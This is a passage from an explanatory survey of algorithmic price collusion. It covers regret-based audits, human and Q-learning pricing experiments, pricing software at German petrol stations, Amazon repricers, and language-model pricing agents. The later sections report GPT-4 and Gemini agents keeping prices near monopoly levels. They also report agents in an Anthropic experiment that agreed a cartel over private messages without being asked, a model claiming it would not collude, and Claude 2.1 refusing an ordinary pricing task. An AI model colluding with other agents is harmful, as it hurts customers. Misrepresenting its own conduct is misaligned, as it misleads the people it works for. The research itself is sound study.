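For example, suppose the product costs nothing to make, customers will pay up to 10, and all of them buy from the cheaper seller. Ordinary competition would push the price close to zero. The entrant instead picks its price at random in each round, with a 51 percent chance of charging 10 and a 49 percent chance of charging 5.

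The first seller can charge 4.99 and always win the customer, which earns 4.99 per round. Or it can charge 9.99 and win only when the entrant charges 10, which earns 5.09 per round on average, so its algorithm learns to charge 9.99. The entrant makes the remaining sales at 5 and earns 2.45 per round on average, far more than under competition. Customers pay about 7.54 on average.

A ban on threats would not cover this behavior, because the entrant's prices do not depend on its rival's and the first seller is choosing its most profitable price. The high prices might also persist after both firms had chosen their software carefully. If the first seller uses an algorithm with a stronger guarantee, called no-swap-regret, the theory yields an equilibrium in the choice of pricing strategies in which neither firm makes threats and prices are within a constant factor of the monopoly price.

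The price depends largely on how the second seller behaves, however. If both sellers use learners of the kind Nisan and Zerah study, prices end up close to competitive. The entrant in the example gets its high price by committing to random prices and sticking to them even when undercutting its rival would earn more in the current round.

### Auditing sellers for regret

That commitment is visible in the data. Against a rival charging 9.99, the entrant could have charged 9.98 and earned 9.98 per round instead of 2.45. The comparison is artificial, because the first seller would have lowered its price in response, but a regulator can use it as a test.

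Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing sellers' pricing records for calibrated regret. The auditor groups the rounds by the price charged and checks, for each group, whether a different price would have earned more. This is stricter than comparing the whole record with one fixed price. A seller whose measured regret is at least twice the permitted level fails with high probability. Hartline and colleagues also require that any algorithm with low regret can be adapted to record the data it needs to pass, while only slightly reducing profit and taking slightly more time.

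The stricter measure, calibrated regret, is necessary. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) gives an example in which both sellers have vanishing regret by the simpler measure while prices stay above the competitive level. That cannot happen if both have vanishing calibrated regret. Both sellers have to pass the stricter test, because a seller that fails it can still manipulate one that passes.

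The audit would also catch ordinary tacit collusion. In the logit market, a seller that holds its price at 1.93 forgoes 0.075 per round by not undercutting, and the auditor counts this as regret even if retaliation would have made the undercut unprofitable. In effect, the rule requires sellers to price as if their rivals will never react. A seller that had learned badly could also fail the audit. The regulator can therefore act on high prices without first settling the dispute over their cause, but a failed audit does not prove collusion.

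### People in the same market

None of this shows that automation raised prices above what people would have set. To find out, Werner put people and Q-learning programs in the same market. Sixty computerised customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller at any price up to 4. Sellers have no costs and choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive benchmark is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. After each round, the game has a 95 percent chance of continuing, which corresponds to δ = 0.95 for the programs. The 313 participants could not communicate. They played three games, lasting 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new partners in each.

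| Average market price | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, second game | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Trained programs | 3.97 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the programs charged significantly more than people in every game. But people also raised their prices well above the competitive price of 1. By their third game, their prices were 61 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, compared with 99 percent for the programs. On these figures, automation accounts for a little over a third of the programs' markup above the competitive price. With three sellers, the programs no longer charged more than people by the third game.

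The people had only 53 rounds of practice. Werner chose the programs' settings by how well the programs performed after training. For two sellers, this favoured programs that learn extremely slowly and would still choose more than a third of their prices at random after 100 million rounds. The comparison therefore shows what carefully trained programs can do, although Werner reports similar results with other settings.

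Replacing only some of the people with programs had mixed effects on prices. With two sellers, the average price was 2.61 when one person faced one program, not significantly different from the 2.48 that two people averaged over all three games. With three sellers, replacing one person with a program lowered the average price from 1.86 to 1.32, while two programs and one person averaged 2.48.

The program's strategy helps to explain these results. It used a form of win-stay, lose-shift: it charged 4 after a round in which everyone charged 4 or everyone charged 1, and otherwise charged 1. A person can exploit this by alternating between 3 and 1. Against two programs, alternating earns 180 and then 20, an average of 100 per round, compared with 80 from always charging 4. Against one program, it earns an average of 105, compared with 120 from always charging 4. Werner estimates that 29 percent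 of participants tried alternating in both settings. When two people faced one program, most failed to coordinate and prices collapsed.

Another program might have had the opposite effect. According to Werner, *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) found that one seller using tit-for-tat, which copies a rival's last move, made three-seller markets more collusive. People may also resist a program's influence. In a pricing game, Rebholz (2025) gave 107 participants advice from an algorithm, some of it biased towards high prices. Prices rose at first but gradually moved back towards equilibrium.

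Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, reached a less alarming result in a game with two actions, cooperate and defect. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12, while mutual defection earns each player 25. The researchers set the reward for mutual cooperation at 32, 40 or 48 and the discount factor at 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. They compared 1,000 pairs of Q-learning programs per setting with human data from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants.

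When the programs used settings based on the 2020 pricing experiment, people cooperated more than the programs in all 12 versions of the game, and the difference was significant in eight. At a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, people cooperated about 60 percent of the time and programs 0.35 percent. When the programs experimented about 50 times as much, they cooperated more than people in two versions, both with a discount factor of 0.95, but by less than four percentage points.

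Werner's two-seller market closely resembles the version of Kasberger and colleagues' game with a reward of 40. A seller in Werner's market earns 180 by undercutting, 120 by sharing the monopoly price and 30 by sharing the competitive price, so the patience needed to sustain cooperation is (180 − 120)/(180 − 30) = 0.4. It is also 0.4 in the logit market and in that version of Kasberger and colleagues' game, where the calculation is (50 − 40)/(50 − 25). People playing that version at a discount factor of 0.95 cooperated 2 percentage points less than the programs that experimented heavily and 27 points more than the standard programs, but the 27-point difference was not statistically significant.

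Differences in training may therefore explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. They cannot easily explain all of it, since Werner's programs set much higher prices than people did, including under other settings. The participants also had different amounts of practice, as they played up to 15 games in Kasberger and colleagues' new sessions and three in Werner's main experiment. Whether automation raises prices in these games depends on the number of sellers, how the programs were trained and how experienced the people they replace are.

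## Pricing software at German petrol stations and on Amazon

The experiments do not show whether commercial pricing software raises prices in real markets. Field studies can compare software with the people it replaced, but researchers seldom see a program's code and often do not know which sellers use one. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) still describes direct empirical evidence as scarce. The software also varies. Vendors of pricing programs for German petrol stations say their products learn from experience, whereas many repricing tools on Amazon apply fixed rules that a seller or vendor chose.

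### Finding the stations that used software

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Germany's disclosure rules let stations and researchers follow every station's prices, so stations can easily detect and punish a rival's price cut. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this price data to compare stations' profit margins before and after they adopted the software.

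No public list showed which stations had bought it. The economists therefore looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's behaviour:

- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly its prices reacted to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how strongly its prices reacted to local weather

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors, explain the procedure. For each measure, they calculated an F-statistic for every week. The more the station's behaviour differed before and after that week, the larger the statistic. The week with the highest value was the most likely date of a change.

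One such break is weak evidence of adoption, since a new manager might also change prices more often. Every record has some week with the highest statistic, even if nothing happened. The economists therefore counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test. Coincidental breaks would have been spread over the whole period, but most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when vendors were advertising the new software. The method can still misclassify a station that changed its pricing policy without buying a program.

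A harder problem is that stations choose whether to adopt pricing software. If a manager buys it because a new competitor is reducing the station's margin, the competitor's effect will look like the software's in a simple before-and-after comparison. The error is in the opposite direction if the manager buys it when business is improving.

The economists dealt with this by using the behaviour of the station's brand. Headquarters may help stations pay for new technology, as some brands did with electronic payment, so a station is more likely to adopt the software when many of its brand's stations are doing so, whatever the local conditions. The economists estimated the software's effect from the part of adoption that the brand's behaviour predicts, a technique called instrumental variables. This works only if the brand's decision affects a station's margin through the software alone. If headquarters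 changed its general pricing policy at the same time, the estimate would wrongly include the effect of that change.

### Margins rose where every local rival adopted

Adopting pricing software raised margins only at German petrol stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. The published abstract gives no percentages, but Clark and Ershov report them from the version the *Journal of Political Economy* accepted.

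| Stations | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | about 15% higher |
| Stations with no local competitor | no increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopting | no increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopting | almost 40% higher than where none adopted |

The last figure is uncertain. A notice for Ershov's 2024 MSI webinar, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, gives it as 30 percent. Either way, pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage, because the margin is only the difference between the retail and wholesale prices. If a station sells petrol at €1.40 a litre with a margin of 8 cents, a 40 percent higher margin adds 3.2 cents, or about 2 percent of the price.

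Writers on AI risk often cite older estimates. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of dangers from interacting AI systems, uses a 2020 draft's estimates of 28 percent for markets with two stations and 9 percent for all stations with competitors. It also states that the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude, which is one of several interpretations of the evidence.

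### Did the software learn to coordinate?

The strongest support for that reading is that margins did not rise at stations without competitors, or at stations that were the only ones in their market to use the software. If the programs had merely predicted demand better, those stations should have benefited too. The software seems to have raised margins by weakening competition between stations that used it.

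Clark and Ershov also report that in markets where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but not more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues found in their simulated sellers, although a simple rule of matching any lower price would produce the same pattern.

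The third piece of evidence is that margins rose only gradually after stations adopted the software, which Frick reads as a sign of a learning curve. A fixed rule would have affected prices as soon as the stations switched it on. econlife's *Algorithmic gasoline prices* (2020), an account of the early draft, reports that the researchers suggested the programs took about a year to learn collusive tactics.

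A year is nevertheless far too short for the kind of learning in the 2020 experiment. Frick notes that prices in the German data change about once an hour, and at that pace the simulated sellers would typically have needed 97 years. Vendors give the German programs a head start by training them on historical prices, sales and costs before use. The programs may also use faster learning methods, but vendors disclose little about how they work.

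The delay has other possible explanations. Managers may have trusted the software with more decisions over time, although vendors say most of their clients let it run without human intervention. Vendors may have improved their products. Stations and drivers may also have needed time to adjust to rivals that responded within minutes, even if those rivals followed fixed rules.

Another possibility is that neighbouring stations bought the same program. Harrington (2024) reports that stations in Germany widely adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. Two copies of a program that receive similar information may raise prices together even if neither has learned to respond to the other. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, notes that most such software runs in the cloud and constantly exchanges information with its users. If a vendor pooled competitors' private data,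 the case would resemble that of the rental software American tenants have challenged in court.

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* offers some evidence for this explanation from battery operators that sell electricity. Bids from the same software provider moved together more than bids from different providers. The gap widened after a disclosure reform in July 2025 gave bidders better information about the state of the market. But bids that move together are not necessarily too high. After the reform, bids rose when electricity was scarce and fell when it was abundant, as they might in a competitive market.

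Clark and Ershov cannot tell which software each station used, so they propose that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing programs. The German study is good evidence that automation raised margins above the level people had set in similar markets. It is plausible, but not yet proven, that the programs learned to collude on their own.

In markets with two stations, margins rose only when both adopted the software, so either station could apparently have prevented the increase by keeping its old pricing methods. It would have had little reason to do so, since adopting the software would have raised its own margin.

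### Automatic repricing on Amazon

Amazon's marketplace often has several sellers of the same product, and software can adjust each seller's price whenever a rival's changes. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a *Financial Times* report on the tools then in use. A seller could set the software to stay exactly $1 below its rivals. More complex programs analysed data to find the price most likely to win a prominent position on the site.

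Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, measured how common pricing software had become on Amazon. According to Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, more than a third of the sellers in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items had automated their pricing by 2015. The share may have been lower across the whole site, because best-sellers probably attract more professional merchants. The figure includes all automated pricing, whether or not the software learned.

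In Website Magazine's *The Buy Box and Algorithmic Pricing in Focus*, Wilson said that 60 percent of automated sellers charged more than the lowest available price. Amazon was still much more likely to feature them in the "buy box", the panel from which shoppers add a product to their cart. A seller that can win this position without the lowest price has less reason to undercut its competitors.

### The book that cost $23 million

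In April 2011 two fixed pricing rules drove up the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics by Peter Lawrence. The biologist Michael Eisen found 15 used copies on Amazon, starting at $35.54. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the prices of the two new copies as $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95.

Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules from them, in a blog post that Adweek quotes. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. A full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

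0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is an increase of nearly 27 percent a day. Starting from the first prices Eisen saw, the two rules produce the following sequence, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Cycles completed | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,000 | $2,198,000 |
| 1 | $2,194,000 | $2,788,000 |
| 5 | $5,681,000 | $7,218,000 |
| 10 | $18,652,000 | $23,699,000 |

The last price matches the peak of $23,698,655.93, which The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic pricing on Amazon* (2011) dates to 18 April. Profnath's owner then noticed and intervened. At this rate, prices double about every three days, so a book that started at $50 would pass $23 million in 55 days.

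Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath wanted to slightly undercut the only other seller of a new copy. Bordeebook may not have had the book, in which case a 27 percent markup would have let it buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit. The prices kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If both sellers had used 0.9983, the product would have been about 0.9966 and the prices would have fallen towards zero. Neither rule had an upper limit or took account of what the book cost or what anyone would pay for it.

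The price spiral was a harmful interaction between two programs that worked as designed, but it was not collusion. The sellers were the main losers, because they priced their copies too high to sell while used copies were available for under $40. Unlike colluding sellers, either of them had a reason to end the spiral and could have done so by adding a price ceiling to its program.

### Repricers that invite rivals to raise prices

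Other tools raise prices deliberately. Musolff studied them on Amazon in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*. At first, sellers that began using repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent. To escape price wars, companies that make the tools developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow.

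Suppose two sellers use pricing tools that take turns undercutting each other by $1, one cut an hour, with a floor of $10. The price soon reaches $10 and stays there. One seller then sets its tool to jump to $20 once a day. The other tool, still following its rule, moves to $19, and the undercutting starts again. The lower price falls from $19 to $10 over ten hours and stays at $10 for the other 14. It averages about $11.90, 19 percent more than before.

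The jump works because the rival's tool follows price increases as readily as cuts. A third seller that kept charging $10 would take all the sales and make the strategy fail, so resetting should work better in markets with few sellers. In Musolff's data, when a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices each eventually rose by 11.4 percent.

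The resulting pattern looks like the Edgeworth cycles in Klein's simulations, but Musolff found a better fit with a model in which sellers choose a repricing strategy and leave the software to carry it out. The model implies that the average price over a cycle will equal the monopoly price, and that cycling and prices could rise significantly if the available tools stay the same. So far cycling is relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller known to use a repricing tool.

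People wrote the rules these tools follow, and sellers use resetting to raise rivals' prices, so it is a weak example of an outcome nobody intended. But it shows that sellers can end a price war without an agreement or a program that learns.

### How a faster seller raises prices

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay describe how prices can rise without any attempt to coordinate. They study five online retailers of allergy drugs. Some retailers could change their prices every hour, others only once a day or once a week. The faster retailers responded to the slower ones' prices. The retailer that updated daily charged about 10 percent more than the fastest.

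Their explanation starts from the order in which sellers set prices. The competitive price of 1.47 in the logit market was calculated for two sellers who set prices at the same time. If one seller updates weekly and the other hourly, the slower seller knows its rival will respond to any new price almost at once, and should choose its price with that response in mind.

In the logit market, if the slow seller raises its price from 1.47 to 1.64 and its rival stays at 1.47, the slow seller's profit falls from 0.223 to 0.201. But a fast rival will raise its own price to 1.54, its most profitable response to 1.64. The slow seller then earns 0.237 and the fast seller 0.294, both more than under ordinary competition. Customers lose about 0.11 each in consumer surplus, more than the sellers' combined gain of 0.086.

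In this example, the fast seller's program always charges whatever price earns the most against the rival's current price, and it never punishes the rival. The slow seller raises its price because it can count on that rule. The fast seller also ends up with the lower price, as in the allergy-drug data.

Each seller is doing the best it can, given the order of moves, so a rule against collusion would not apply. MacKay and Brown argued to the United Kingdom's competition regulator that algorithms can produce higher prices without collusion.

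A difference in speed alone does not explain the German results, because margins did not rise when only one of several stations adopted the software. But Brown and MacKay also show that if every seller uses fast automated pricing, the sellers' pricing rules can support collusive prices without the usual collusive strategies. This is another possible explanation for the German results, and it involves no learning.

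*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, a later paper by the same authors, considers a fast seller that commits to a harsher rule. Suppose its program charges 1.69 as long as the slower seller charges 2.00, and otherwise drops to cost, 1.00. In the logit market, the slower seller earns 0.18 by charging 2.00 and at most 0.07 at any other price. It will charge 2.00 even if it cares only about today's profit, because the fast seller reacts before the slower one can profit from a price cut. The fast seller earns 0.44, more than the 0.337 each would earn if both charged the monopoly price.

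Brown and MacKay prove that one seller can force prices up in this way even when its rival is too short-sighted to collude. In their simulations, the slower seller learns by trial and error and soon charges higher prices, while the faster seller exploits it with a fixed rule.

Learning programs do not always raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) combines simulations with a large dataset from Amazon to study sellers that set both advertising and prices. When shoppers find it hard to search for alternatives, the learning programs can coordinate on prices below the competitive level.

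### AI pricing across the American economy

These studies cover a few markets, but Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, looked for AI pricing across the United States. They searched online job advertisements from 2010 to early 2024, counting those that asked for AI skills and contained the word "pricing". The share of such jobs among all pricing jobs rose more than tenfold, but from a very low base, and peaked at 1.5 percent in 2021.

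This indirect measure misses petrol stations that buy finished software and includes firms that may be hiring to serve clients. The consulting firm Deloitte advertised the most AI pricing jobs, according to the Kansas City Fed (2026), the regional central bank where Adams works. The advertisements also do not show whether the resulting system learned its prices or applied a rule that its engineers had estimated from data.

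Firms that adopted AI pricing had faster growth in sales, employment, assets and markups (the amount by which prices exceed costs). The Kansas City Fed estimates that each additional percentage point of AI jobs among a firm's pricing jobs is associated with 0.3 percent of cumulative growth in markups. These are correlations, and firms that were already larger and more productive were more likely to adopt AI pricing.

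Adams and colleagues explain the higher markups with a model of a monopolist that does not know exactly what its customers will pay. AI helps it find out, so it can set prices closer to the most profitable level. Because the model contains no competitors, rising markups among AI adopters are not, by themselves, a sign of collusion. The German study is more informative about collusion because it compared stations with and without rivals.

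## Language models told to maximise profit

A large language model can set prices as soon as a seller describes the job in ordinary words. It doesn't need training in the seller's market, which is the main practical obstacle to using Q-learning programs. Companies have begun to use such tools, and Fish and colleagues mention airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, as well as Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Their experiment put two language-model agents into the logit market, where competing sellers charge 1.47 and a monopolist charges 1.93.

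### What the agents saw

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiments in December 2023 and January 2024 using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They chose it by asking five models to price a product that had no competitor. GPT-4 settled near the monopoly price in all three of its runs, and none of the other models did so in any run. Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of its three runs.

In every period each agent received a text containing:

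- a short instruction about its goal
- its cost per unit and a warning against prices above a certain ceiling
- both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, with its own sales and profit
- the plans and insights it had written down in the previous period

The model replied with its reasoning, a new set of notes and a price. The notes matter because it otherwise keeps nothing from one period to the next. In a separate test without a rival, GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes and in only six of 12 when the researchers erased them.

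The agents did not know the demand formula, and nobody told them that the other seller was a program. They could not exchange messages. The instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

### Two instructions, two price levels

Both prompts told the agent to "maximize the user's profit in the long run" and to explore many pricing strategies, and they differed only in the next few phrases. One, here called the profit prompt, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the sales prompt, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

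Fish and colleagues tested each prompt in 21 runs of 300 periods, giving both sellers the same prompt, and averaged the results over the last 50 periods. Both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. The profit prompt led to much higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum.

| | Average price | Profit per seller | Profit gain Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
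| Competition | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt | 1.69 | 0.286 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, profit prompt | higher, sometimes above 1.93 | close to 0.337 | close to 1 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 0.272 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly | 1.93 | 0.337 | 1 |

The sales prompt probably lowered prices by changing how the agents used what they already knew about demand, rather than by telling them something new. When asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would sell more, agents with either prompt answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials.

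The effect also appeared in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same amount to both, so competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value and their profits down to zero. Each agent earned 11.5 percent of the item's value on average when told in the prompt that lower winning bids bring higher profits, and 0.6 percent when told that higher bids win more often.

Fish and colleagues also added to the sales prompt that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Impatience should make collusion harder to sustain, as it did for the Q-learning programs. But the language-model agents charged 1.685 on average, almost exactly as before, and their plans mentioned price wars more often. The instruction gave no discount factor, however, and a seller can prefer early profit and still be patient enough to collude.

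A shopkeeper could hardly predict any of this from the prompt, and asking the model would not help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

The last experimental row of the table comes from February 2026, when Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. Prices were again well above the competitive level despite the model's greater reasoning ability, but profits were lower than GPT-4's. Two sellers that both held a steady price of 1.79 would earn about 0.325 each. The average profit was 0.272, so prices must have varied widely between runs, sellers or periods. The median run had a price of 1.72 and a profit of 0.292.

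### Replacing an agent's plan

One possible explanation comes from the agents' notes, some of which contain warnings against starting a price war. Such warnings were more common under the profit prompt. But a model's account of its reasoning may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation to test whether the words in the notes affected the price.

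The researchers reset a finished run to an earlier period and kept the price history. They replaced the agent's plan with a single sentence, such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war", with a reference to lost profit. They also deleted the agent's insights, which might have contradicted the new plan. The agent then chose a price, and the researchers compared it with the price in the original run.

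They did this with three such sentences, for both agents in all 42 runs and in each of periods 2 to 13, which gives 3,024 comparisons (3 × 42 × 2 × 12). The implanted sentence raised the price by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The increase was 0.058 in runs with the sales prompt and 0.020 in runs with the profit prompt, presumably because agents with the profit prompt were already cautious about cutting prices.

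Deleting the old notes is unlikely to explain the price change by itself. In a second set of implants, the researchers deleted exactly the same notes, but the new plan recommended undercutting the rival, and the price fell by 0.038. The difference between the two sets must come from the content of the plan.

So the written plans influence prices, and concern about price wars is one reason they are high. It may not be the main reason, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mention a price war. The test also covers only the first few periods, so it is better evidence of how prices rose than of what kept them high at the end.

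### Weak retaliation

An agent may avoid cutting its price for fear of a price war, even if its rival would never have started one. To test whether the agents actually retaliated, Fish and colleagues used data from periods 101 to 300 to estimate how each seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period.

Under the profit prompt, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, a seller cut its own by about 0.010 on average in the next period. Roughly half of any change in a seller's own price carried over to the following period, so the response faded gradually. Under the sales prompt, the response was only about 0.002, and less of it carried over. Fish and colleagues conclude that the pattern is consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, and that the scheme is steeper under the prompt that produced higher prices.

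The direction of the response fits that reading, but the response is too small. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.58. According to the estimates for the profit prompt, the other would eventually lower its price by about 0.04, to 1.74. The seller that cut first would then earn 0.338 per period instead of 0.323, so undercutting would pay. The Q-learning sellers responded far more harshly to even a tiny cut.

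This calculation uses the average response to small price movements to predict the response to a large cut, which might be much harsher. The estimate is also imprecise, and a response near the top of its plausible range would make the cut roughly break even. Still, the price data do not show that retaliation was strong enough to deter undercutting.

Fish and colleagues also paired a profit-prompt seller with a sales-prompt seller. Both charged supracompetitive prices, but the sales-prompt seller charged less and earned more. The profit-prompt seller set lower prices than it did against another profit-prompt seller, but not low enough to remove its rival's advantage. In terms of the five tests, the agents may have fallen some way short of their best responses because they were deterred by a threat that existed mainly in their own plans.

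### What happens when agents see less

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that high prices depend heavily on the information a seller gives its model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the set-up with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the profit prompt, which they call "collusion-prone". Prices in the same logit market were again near the monopoly level.

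They then changed one feature at a time and ran each version five times. Restricting the agent to a list of 21 prices made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the period-by-period history with a summary, roughly halved the rise above the competitive price. In the most altered version, the agent saw only a summary of its own results and, every 50 periods, chose a set of probabilities from which the software drew its prices. The average price in that version was about 1.53, which is 13 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Individual runs varied widely, so these figures are rough.

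The notes changed along with the prices. When agents saw the rival's prices in full, between 96 and 99 percent of their notes discussed the rival, such as how to avoid price wars or hold a high price for the other seller to follow. With summaries and hidden prices, the share was 3 to 6 percent, and the agents wrote about which of their own prices had sold well. This agrees with the implantation test, since an agent that never sees its rival's prices has little reason to plan around the rival's reactions.

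High prices persisted even when the products were identical and every customer bought from the cheapest seller. Most conventional learning programs end up pricing close to cost in such a market. Customers kept only 15 percent of the value the market created when both sellers used the original set-up, compared with 95 percent when both used price probabilities and summaries of their own results.

Hiding prices does not reliably prevent high prices, however. In one run, an agent with the full history competed against an agent of the same model that received summaries, and each could see the other's prices. The first agent held its price at the maximum of 0.36 for the last 100 periods. The second matched it two thirds of the time, undercut it slightly the rest of the time, and took 66 percent of the profit, but the first did not retaliate. In another run, the second agent could not see its rival's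 price, and the average market price fell to 0.26, still about twice the top of the competitive range. The second agent had worked out from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

Bichler and colleagues avoid the word collusion and do not claim that these price patterns are equilibria.

### The slow-learning objection

The language-model agents reached high prices within 300 periods, or twelve and a half days of hourly repricing, whereas the Q-learning sellers would have needed decades. The agents' earlier general training on enormous amounts of text took the place of learning in the market. Den Boer and colleagues had also asked for a demonstration with random and initially unknown demand. Fish and colleagues come close to providing one, because their agents were never given the demand formula and prices stayed high when random shocks made demand vary.

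Critics of Q-learning also objected that no sensible firm would choose it, and the evidence on this is mixed. Bichler and colleagues matched a Gemini agent against four standard learning programs for 2,000 periods each, and the agent took 71 to 72 percent of the profit. But the agent saw only summaries of its own results, and it won by undercutting programs that were still experimenting.

An agent with the original set-up did badly against a program that uses its rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. The program priced just below the agent's high price and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. The agent gave up its high price only after about 200 periods. A firm that expects competent rivals would have reason to avoid such an agent, unless the rivals were using one too.

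These experiments are still artificial in several ways. Both sellers start at the same time, usually with the same model and prompt, so the complaint that simulated sellers are synchronised still applies. Each sells one product in an unchanging market, with no stock to manage, no new competitors and no manager checking the prices. Asking a large model for a new price each period also costs money, which matters for cheap goods.

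The origin of the behaviour is also unclear. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that the models absorbed ideas about pricing from published research and court cases on collusion. Nobody instructed the agents to avoid price wars, but if this explanation is right, they did not get the idea from market data alone.

### Choosing quantities instead of prices

Much of the same behaviour appears when sellers decide how much to produce and the market sets the price. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested this with GPT-4 between August 2024 and March 2025. Two identical firms each chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs.

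The price in this market is 300 divided by total output, so customers always spend 300 in total, and producing less cuts costs without reducing the firms' combined revenue. If the firms compete, each produces 150 units, the price is 1 and each earns 60. If both cut output to 75, the price doubles and each earns 97.5. But if one firm then raised its output to 137, it would earn about 110 and its rival would earn 54.

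In nine runs of 300 periods, two GPT-4 agents restricted their output and kept the price above the competitive level. Average prices ranged from about 10 percent above that level to roughly double it. These figures cannot be converted into a profit gain Δ. That scale needs a monopoly price as its upper end, and this market has none because combined profit keeps rising as output shrinks towards zero.

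The study's most useful results come from pairing GPT-4 with other opponents. When the rival always produced the competitive quantity, GPT-4 settled on that quantity too, in all three runs. When the rival always chose its most profitable reply to the previous period, average prices were 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01. GPT-4 could evidently find the competitive quantity, which the prompt had given it as the firm's most recent production, but two GPT-4 agents playing each other moved away from it.

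Deshpande and Jacobson call the result a deliberate strategic choice. As further evidence, they note that the agents chose nearly the best level of investment while producing far too little. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the prompt told the agents that they had invested the maximum last time, and the maximum was the right answer. A steady opponent is also easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. The experiment makes simple incompetence an unlikely explanation, but it did not test whether either agent would punish the other for producing more.

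### When the agents can talk

In all these experiments the agents could influence each other only through the market, so any collusion was tacit. If agents can also send each other messages, they can explicitly agree to collude.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, describes a pricing game with both conditions. Between three and eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. In one version, they could message each other privately, and they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market into niches. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

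The agents formed what amounted to a cartel, although nobody had asked them to. They proposed it, discussed it and agreed to it in plain words, so an investigator with access to the messages would not need to infer collusion from prices. Fish and colleagues point to a similar experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which language models also used the available means of communication to collude.

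When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because competition also produces identical prices when sellers have the same costs and customers buy from the cheapest. Only prices well above cost would distinguish collusion from competition. Anthropic's brief account gives no price levels for this version and reports no test of whether the agents would retaliate against a price cut.

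The agents may also have matched prices because they were so similar. In other experiments from the same account, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently gave their branch of the code the same name, and several agents with no guidance on subject matter gave their short stories the same title. Similarity could produce matching high prices without any agent policing the others, as with petrol stations that bought the same software. It can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents, which could talk to each other, all settled on the same strategy, then defected at the same moment and ruined their own rewards.

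## Markets where sellers use different language models

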